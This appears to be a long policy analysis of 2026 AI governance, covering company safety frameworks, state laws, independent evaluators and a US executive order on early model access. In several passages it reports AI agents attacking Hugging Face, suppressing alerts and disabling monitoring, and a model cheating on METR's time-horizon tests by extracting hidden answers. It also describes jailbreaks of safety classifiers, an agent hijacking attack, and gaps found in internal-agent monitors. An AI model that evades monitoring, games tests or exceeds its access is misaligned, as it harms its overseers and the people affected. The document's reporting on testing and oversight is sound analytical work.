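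OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's promises both depend on what competitors do. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it confirms that a rival has gone ahead without them, while Anthropic must delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals' models or safeguards. When neither company knows what its competitors are doing, which is often the case, OpenAI must still keep its safeguards but Anthropic doesn't have to delay.

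Critics also objected to other parts of the April 2025 rewrite. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced and pointed to the old definition of Critical, which covered content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that the company had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models and left this out of its list of changes. If he was right, readers can't rely on a company's published list of changes and have to compare the two versions themselves.

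*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an online forum, was more favorable, praising the framework's clearer structure and its attention to models that might act against their developers during internal use. But it objected that OpenAI generally didn't specify a required level of assurance for its safeguards, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### Is a pledge useless if rivals continue?

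The argument that a lone pledge achieves nothing is strongest for misuse. If three companies offer equally capable models and one withdraws its own, a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can still use another.

Anthropic's argument that one company's pause could make things worse is much weaker for accidents. Suppose, in an invented example, that three developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a disaster with their own models. The chance of at least one disaster is about 5.9%. If one developer stops, it falls to about 4.0%. The pause would make things worse only if the yearly risk from each of the other two rose to about 3%. Anthropic's argument requires an increase like this. It could happen if rivals rush to take the absent company's customers or if fewer people do safety research, but nobody has measured either effect.

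The attack on Hugging Face was an accident of this type. OpenAI's agents carried it out from OpenAI's systems, and better isolation of those systems would have prevented it regardless of what Anthropic or Google did.

The pauses of 2026 also suggest that a leading company can withstand a stop of some weeks. OpenAI paused training in September and still released GPT-6.2 in November. In People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company acknowledges that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, adds that OpenAI paused without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. A year-long pause would be much harder to withstand, and Anthropic's old pledge could have required one.

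Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded by proposing common standards that would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Promises that depend on competitors' behaviour face the same verification problem, because a company can keep them honestly only if it can find out what its competitors have built.

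### OpenAI's revision after the summer of 2026

OpenAI changed its practices before it changed its published framework. In August 2026, while it was still rewriting the framework, it required its new monitoring for its most capable training runs, according to The Next Web. In September it rated Astra Critical under the April 2025 version and released the model two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards.

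A company that interprets its own safety thresholds can sometimes change how they apply without amending them. Outsiders had already asked whether OpenAI was applying its rule too late. In July, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the model in the Hugging Face attack appeared to meet the Critical definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, read the definition the same way because the model had worked independently for a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's specific questions.

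On September 28, OpenAI set out a stricter approach to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Under the April 2025 text, it needed safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. It now wrote that structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, whatever the model's rating. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments for deploying a system, whereas OpenAI also wanted them during training.

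The company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve. In November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It does not appear to have published a successor to the April 2025 framework by the end of November.

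OpenAI said it tightened the rules because developing and testing models internally is becoming more dangerous. Under the April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews every covered release, but in November OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. This could be careless drafting in a blog post. If the new framework has the same wording, management could choose when to ask for advice.

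Accounts also differ on who does the work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What state law makes enforceable

GovAI notes that company frameworks were a foundation for new laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

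California's law requires a company to publish a safety framework and follow it, but gives the state little control over what the framework says. The law lists topics the framework must address, such as capability thresholds and the adequacy of safeguards, and the company decides where to set the thresholds. The company could lawfully replace a promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing if it published the change and gave a reason, which no official has to accept. It would violate the law if it broke the original promise while that promise was still in the framework.

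Companies can also keep their most demanding promises out of the document that the law covers. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond the legal requirements. Breaking those extra promises does not automatically violate SB 53. However, the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company could still violate it by claiming to keep a voluntary promise it had broken.

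New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, works much like California's law. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and they have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition, which was the state's strongest control over the content of companies' safety rules.

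Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. These should mainly help ensure that companies follow their own rules, because an auditor can look for a breach before an incident or a whistleblower reveals one. An audit can't do much about a weak rule, because a company can easily follow it. Anthropic's policy already provides for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks only whether the company followed its main procedures and does not judge the results.

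California is seeking changes at OpenAI through a lawsuit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16, 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, it is the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks, and it accuses the company of violating consumer-protection law and creating a public nuisance. Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. In Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also points to OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, which the company relies on heavily. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

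The deception claim concerns whether OpenAI's statements matched its conduct, so a company could reduce its legal risk by promising less. Promising less would be less effective against the nuisance claim. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, and a judge who agreed could impose requirements that OpenAI's leadership could not change.

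## Government and independent testers, and what their findings can stop

No government or private tester in Britain or the United States can order an AI developer to hold back a model. Testers can advise the developer, which may ignore them. They can also publish their findings and hope that customers, journalists and lawmakers put pressure on the company. So far they have mostly had to rely on advice, and the main disputes of 2026 were about what they could publish.

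The two best-known government testers, in Britain and the United States, date from November 2023. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Among private testers, METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their developers, and SecureBio studies biological risks.

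### A pre-release test, step by step

Both independent and government testers need a developer's agreement before they can start a test, so the developer chooses who tests its models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

Private testers usually sign a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or free use of its models, and that some decline. The company says payment never depends on the result, but a tester who hopes for another contract may still be reluctant to embarrass the client. METR avoids part of this problem by taking no money from AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists individual donors,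 philanthropic organisations and the UK AI Security Institute among METR's funders.

The developer next decides what the testers can use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means, so developers have a lot of room to decide.

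Developers have some good reasons to be careful. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a hacking test. That month, METR also reported two security incidents of its own. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A tester who holds an unrestricted hacking model probably needs security about as good as the developer's.

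The developer also controls how long testers have, because it sets the release date. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies for the longest continuous period they had given an outside tester before a release. One company answered more than three weeks, and another more than two. Typical periods were presumably shorter, since the question asked for the longest. For comparison, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking only some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

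Testers have the most freedom during the tests themselves, but the model can spoil the results. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the cheating:

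| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it, so the independent assessment relied partly on the developer's own evidence.

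The testers then report to the developer, which decides who reads their findings and what to do about them. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b could become if someone retrained it to do harm. Few outsiders have the equipment for such an experiment, so the company ran it internally and asked METR and others to review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI had set guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and it could have rejected all 17. It changed the experiment after the feedback, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the rest.

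METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol test. The summary came out on June 26, the day OpenAI released the model, so the public could not react to it before the launch. METR says that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But it warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not mistake the evaluation for robust formal oversight. METR had accepted the same kind of review for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

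The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published contain a more serious restriction, which would make the findings with the largest effect on a release the hardest to publish. One excerpt treats as confidential anything a tester discovers by using a model that is still unreleased when the tester wants to publish. If OpenAI cancelled a model because of a tester's findings, the tester would need the company's written permission to disclose them. Another excerpt lets confidentiality expire after two years, except for trade secrets.

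### Findings that changed a safeguard

The clearest example of testers improving a safeguard before release involves the American and British governments. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that their testers had attacked several versions of the classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. The testers could get past an early version by adding a false statement to a prompt, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the request. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges to disguise them. Anthropic says it fixed the first weakness and restructured the whole safeguard because of the second.

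In July 2025, the American centre worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. The centre's team found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a hijacking attack, in which an outsider gets the agent to follow malicious instructions. The combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website the user had logged into.

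OpenAI had given the centre early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped the team understand how the system was built. But the team attacked the released version, so every check before the launch had already missed the flaws. With longer access before release, the team might have caught them, but this is uncertain because it needed further analysis to recognise that they were dangerous.

In both cases the developer could fix the flaw and keep its product, so it had good reason to take the advice. There is no public case in which outside testers persuaded a company to cancel a frontier model. The contract terms could have kept such a case secret, but it would be unwise to assume that one occurred.

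Other findings changed what a company wrote about a risk. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its February 2026 report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. By March 3 Anthropic had sent a revised version, and METR (2026) expected the public report to change to match it. The model was already on sale, so the review could not delay its launch.

Testers have also found gaps in companies' monitoring of their own models. After the three-week exercise in March, METR reported "several novel vulnerabilities" in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. In October 2026 it reported a similar result at OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked for three weeks with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI had made this kind of monitoring central to its safety plans after the Hugging Face attack, so the finding may matter more than another benchmark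 score.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR gives a strong reason for testers to work inside a company. GPT-5.6 Sol had obvious faults, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and METR took some comfort from how easily OpenAI had detected them. If a later model shows fewer faults, it may have become safer or may have learned to evade monitoring. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

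On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact. Independent evaluation was one of its four measures, but the signatories did not specify how the evaluations should work.

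The companies and the evaluators then argued over who would control the reports. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. The companies also worried that an evaluator might carry secrets to a rival. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. This would protect secrets but could make other staff less willing to speak openly.

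Ten days later, Anthropic settled its terms with METR and announced them in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing what they cover.

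These terms are much better than those METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic doesn't offer them to everyone. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, apart from redactions. METR is in the top tier. Anthropic told Reuters that it kept the right to approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. That is understandable, but a new firm may be the most willing to criticise.

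Anthropic also says that evaluators should neither own shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it. One of its evaluators is Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Accenture is so large that it may not strictly depend on Anthropic, but a partner with that much at stake is a doubtful choice for an independent evaluator.

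On November 16, OpenAI announced that it had signed agreements with four organisations, which it connected to its commitments under the accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Most internal systems open to risk-assessment staff | Its own findings, apart from narrow redactions |
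| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, in agreed models and periods | Two reports, apart from confidential details |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second assessment was still under discussion | Public reporting planned, on terms less clear than Apollo's |
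| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Findings, but no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

A company can limit an evaluator without changing the final report, as OpenAI can under its terms with Apollo. Apollo's staff may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, and must send follow-up questions about confidential information through the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish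 it independently.

In return, Apollo may tell readers what it was unable to examine and when OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this an essential part of the agreement. It is a useful protection because it lets readers distinguish "we found no subversion" from "we could not check". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. This is one report from a minor outlet, but the published terms make the concern plausible.

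The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. The pilots are short, the evaluators cannot see the company's internal Slack messages, and none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This last omission matters most for internal review. Transluce's six-week project covers only the tests, which Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as measures of behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it in early 2027 with about eight weeks of work that would include examining how test results inform release decisions.

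Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also objected to the terms. They had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them over how they shared information with outside collaborators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he watched auditors bargain for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. The published terms support the researchers' main complaint, though the three may be angry at their former employer. Their dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

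Even a tester with good access may soften a report to keep that access. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack and eventually spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and told Reuters that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They praised OpenAI's eventual openness but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after an incident had influenced what they wrote and redacted.

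### Who controls the American centre

The pressure on CAISI comes mainly from other parts of its own government. In 2024 it had a central position among them. President Biden's national security memorandum that October made CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary testing before and after release. A month later the institute set up and chaired the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health.

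The institute coordinated testing but had no authority over the other agencies. The memorandum assigned classified nuclear tests to the Energy Department and classified cyber tests to the National Security Agency. Still, a company with a new model knew to contact the institute first, and the institute was part of a civilian standards body that could publish its results.

The Trump administration kept the institute in 2025 under a new name, then weakened its position within a few months of 2026:

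- In April a former Anthropic researcher became the centre's director, and the White House asked him to resign within days. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic.
- In May White House officials told the centre to take down an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI, while they finished the executive order on early access to models.
- In June, after Trump signed the order, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments.
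- On June 5 Trump signed another national security memorandum, NSPM-11. Its section on AI threats includes security officials but leaves out the centre.

The Hindustan Times attributes most of this to unnamed people familiar with the events. They described the June order as a win for Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had both wanted security to count for more in model evaluations. Some of their colleagues were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

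The centre's omission from NSPM-11 is weaker evidence than the other events. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that, under the memorandum, the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and Cairncross's office are to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. The purpose is to get advanced models to military and intelligence staff faster, which is a different job from testing them, although the relationships seem similar to the centre's old role as first contact. The drafters may have left the centre out because it had little to do with that purpose, but this explains less well why it is missing from the section on threats.

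Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's staff were informally reporting to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The director who took over after April had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The Commerce Secretary is still formally responsible for the centre under such an arrangement, so if a finding is suppressed, Congress won't easily learn who ordered it.

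The halt on publication removed the centre's main way to pressure developers, because a company that disliked its advice no longer had to worry that customers would read it. The centre's staff continued to evaluate models and coordinate with other agencies, so developers could still get private advice.

The centre's budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, makes it easier to sideline. METR, a private nonprofit, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, though the figures are not strictly comparable because donors may pay over several years. An agency with as little money as the centre must rely on others for computing power, expertise or classified facilities. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic offered the centre computing power and staff, which would help it but also make it more dependent on a company it tests.

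Security officials have a reasonable case for more control. A model such as Claude Mythos Preview can find flaws in software that hospitals and banks use, and a detailed public report could show attackers what to try. The officials may also know from intelligence which attacks foreign governments are attempting, and civilian testers without that information could miss them. The centre could still publish a model's overall score, or its conclusion that a safeguard is weak, and keep the working attack secret.

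In a policy proposal in June, OpenAI asked for more resources and responsibilities for the centre. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised the staff's sophisticated testing and their relationships with leading companies. OpenAI had an interest in a stronger centre, because a familiar tester with no power to block its models would be easier to deal with than several security agencies, which might deem a model risky and slow its release. OpenAI's argument may still be right, since the centre's staff found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that the company had missed.

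David Sacks's warning about overzealous testing applied to both the centre and the security agencies, so moving the work to the NSA would not satisfy him. Duplicate tests would be worse from his point of view, and the centre's defenders should agree with him on this.

Critics of the White House arrangement worry that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, but more money would be of limited benefit to the public if the centre still couldn't publish its findings.

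### Should a tester be able to stop a release?

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that laws requiring transparency were no longer enough. He wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had shown AI models to be "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. According to The Decoder, his proposal would let a government agency block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. The proposal goes well beyond the audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

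The power to block a launch would fix the main weakness of testers' advice, which is that the company with the most to gain from launching decides whether to follow it. Testers could also withhold approval until the developer gave them more time and fuller access than five days with a restricted version of the model.

AI testers mostly lack agreed tests like those aircraft inspectors use. Suppose a law blocked any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed at 11.3 hours under METR's usual method, but failed at 71 hours if METR had discarded the cheating attempts. A company that lost hundreds of millions of dollars because of that choice of method would go to court. An agency could use its judgment instead of a fixed number, as OpenAI does with its own thresholds, but it would then have to justify blocking one company's model while allowing a rival's similar one.

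The Fable 5 shutdown suggests what can go wrong. A jailbreak by Amazon researchers led to it, although the government had no agreed scale for judging how serious the jailbreak was. None of the American centre's more than 40 evaluations is known to have led to a shutdown.

A formal veto would also make control of the tester more valuable to politicians and companies. If Congress gave CAISI a veto now, the White House would effectively hold it, because it has already removed one director within days and brought the staff under one of its own offices. The centre would first need a leader whom the president could not easily dismiss, and enough money to check developers' claims without their help.

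## The United States order on early government access to AI models

Executive Order 14409 was the U.S. government's main attempt in 2026 to get regular access to powerful models before their release. It needed only the president's signature, and no department had a formal right to block it. Even so, the first signing ceremony was called off hours before it was due to begin, and the order came back twelve days later with a shorter review period.

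### From Mythos to a draft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Federal agencies meanwhile rushed to get access to the model.

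They had to ask Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. Earlier in the year the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had not usually dealt with AI policy. But Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports, citing sources, that Bessent's worries about the financial sector persuaded her to help reopen contact with Anthropic.

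Officials first discussed much stronger measures than the ones they eventually drafted. Kevin Hassett, who runs the White House's National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models, similar to the way the Food and Drug Administration approves new medicines. The administration also seemed to be considering requiring companies to share models with the government before general release. CSIS reports that the industry and other parts of the White House resisted both ideas.

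Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his technology chief, Emil Michael, were among the "AI hawks" who feared that the technology would be abused or end up in China, according to White House officials quoted by TechCentral.ie. Wiles and Bessent took a middle position and wanted companies to show the government new models voluntarily. The most prominent sceptic was David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, who had left the administration in March to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Inside the White House, Hassett's own deputy, Ryan Baasch, kept arguing for Sacks's approach.

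A White House team spent months negotiating and consulted a range of industry executives, according to Mint. Mythos became public only about six weeks before the planned signing, so some of this work probably started before then.

### What the May draft offered

Most of the draft concerned the government's own defences. Agencies were to protect their networks and hire more cybersecurity specialists, and the Treasury was to run a clearinghouse through which companies and officials would find and patch software flaws. One section would have set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to the most capable new AI models for up to 90 days.

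CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* cites a former federal official who had seen the draft and explained its purpose. The official said that in earlier tests companies had done "a lot of hand holding" and had largely explained their own models to officials, but that agencies now felt ready to examine a model themselves. This may be why officials wanted so much time, since independent tests usually take longer than a guided demonstration.

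Some companies preferred 14 days, according to CNN's *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes). Testers might also have struggled to keep up with 90-day reviews. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites the policy analyst Neil Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. If each had spent 90 days in review, the government would have been testing about six models at any time, compared with two under a 30-day limit.

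Industry sources had other objections, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One asked why the Treasury should lead on software flaws when CISA and NIST had the expertise, and whether a company would have to wait 90 days before showing its model to allied governments. Such a wait could have delayed tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

The draft also didn't settle what officials should do if they found a model dangerous. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported this gap the day before the planned signing, and it remained in the final order. Some of Trump's own supporters wanted the government to go much further. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had just written to him calling for mandatory testing.

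### The withdrawal on May 21

The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on the afternoon of May 21. It canceled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He added that the order "could've been a blocker".

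Accounts differ on who changed the president's mind. Politico and other outlets reported that Sacks had phoned him that morning without telling White House staff. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called. Axios reported that all three men had spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called the claim false and said that the president had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Both had an obvious reason to deny it, but their claim about timing is specific, and nobody has published a call record that would settle it.

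Sacks's part is much better supported. He appears in every detailed account, and Mint reports that Wiles told others he had persuaded Trump in a last-minute call. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which printed the draft in full, dates his objections to Wednesday night instead of Thursday morning. He may have spoken to Trump twice.

Trump may not have needed much persuading. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Politico reported a more mundane explanation, that several chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies. That might explain a postponement, but not why the text later changed.

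Wiles and Bessent were caught off guard and unhappy, according to Mint. They had some reason to think that Sacks would not object. Earlier that week, science adviser Michael Kratsios, staff secretary Will Scharf and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had briefed him on the order, and he had told them he could live with it, according to the Washington Post, as quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard*.

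Sacks's main argument was that a voluntary review could one day become compulsory. The draft had a clause against this, which Frazier and Rozenshtein treat as a sign of how mild the order was. But a president can replace an executive order at any time, so the clause offered developers limited protection. Sacks's concern was real, though he raised it when Bessent and Wiles had no chance to answer it. Frazier and Rozenshtein are more persuasive when they criticise the White House for having no reliable process for resolving such disagreements. They also warn that without an order, officials would continue to seek access through back channels, on terms that varied from case to case.

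### How the order came back

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the proposal. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that their models were becoming more powerful, so it could not put off an order forever. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday, June 1, with Sacks on the phone. Trump decided that enough of the industry would accept 30 days, and approved the order that night. Aides drafted the final wording the next morning, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump signed it that day without a ceremony, Newsday reported.

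The delay also affected talks with China. Bessent wanted to explore a similar arrangement there, but WIRED's sources said the talks had waited for the administration to settle its policy at home.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who gave Sacks much of the credit for the final terms. The source said Sacks secured the 30-day limit and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, and that he and Baasch pushed for the language ruling out licences. The last two claims call for some caution, because the framework in the leaked draft was already voluntary and the draft contained the same language on licences. Sacks and Baasch may have won those points before May 21, or stopped someone from removing them afterwards. Of the three terms, only the shorter period is a change from the draft.

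### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, contains all the provisions on access to new models. The section differs very little from the draft.

| Provision | May draft | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest period of government access | 90 days | 30 days |
| Event from which the period counts back | Planned release to "other trusted partners" | Same |
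| Who represents Commerce in consultations | Director of NIST | Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST |
| Who makes the "covered frontier model" determination | NSA director | Same |
| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Same |
| Licence or preclearance | Not authorised by this section | Same |

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to design the classified tests and the voluntary framework. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the science adviser and the Commerce Secretary. The May draft already included the Commerce Department through NIST, so the signed order raised the rank of the department's representative without adding a new agency.

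The order doesn't say which of the three designers leads, and readers have interpreted it differently. Ropes & Gray describes a group of agencies led by the NSA. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA first for the classified tests but the Treasury first for the voluntary framework. These readings imply that different agencies would write the first draft, and the drafter usually has more influence over a text than the officials who comment on it.

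The NSA director has the clearest individual power, which is to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The order does not specify which official then applies the threshold to a particular model, but Ropes & Gray and BGR both read it as giving the NSA the final determination. NIST is not on the list of those the director must consult, so the department with the civilian testing centre has a say in the framework, but the director need not consult it on the threshold.

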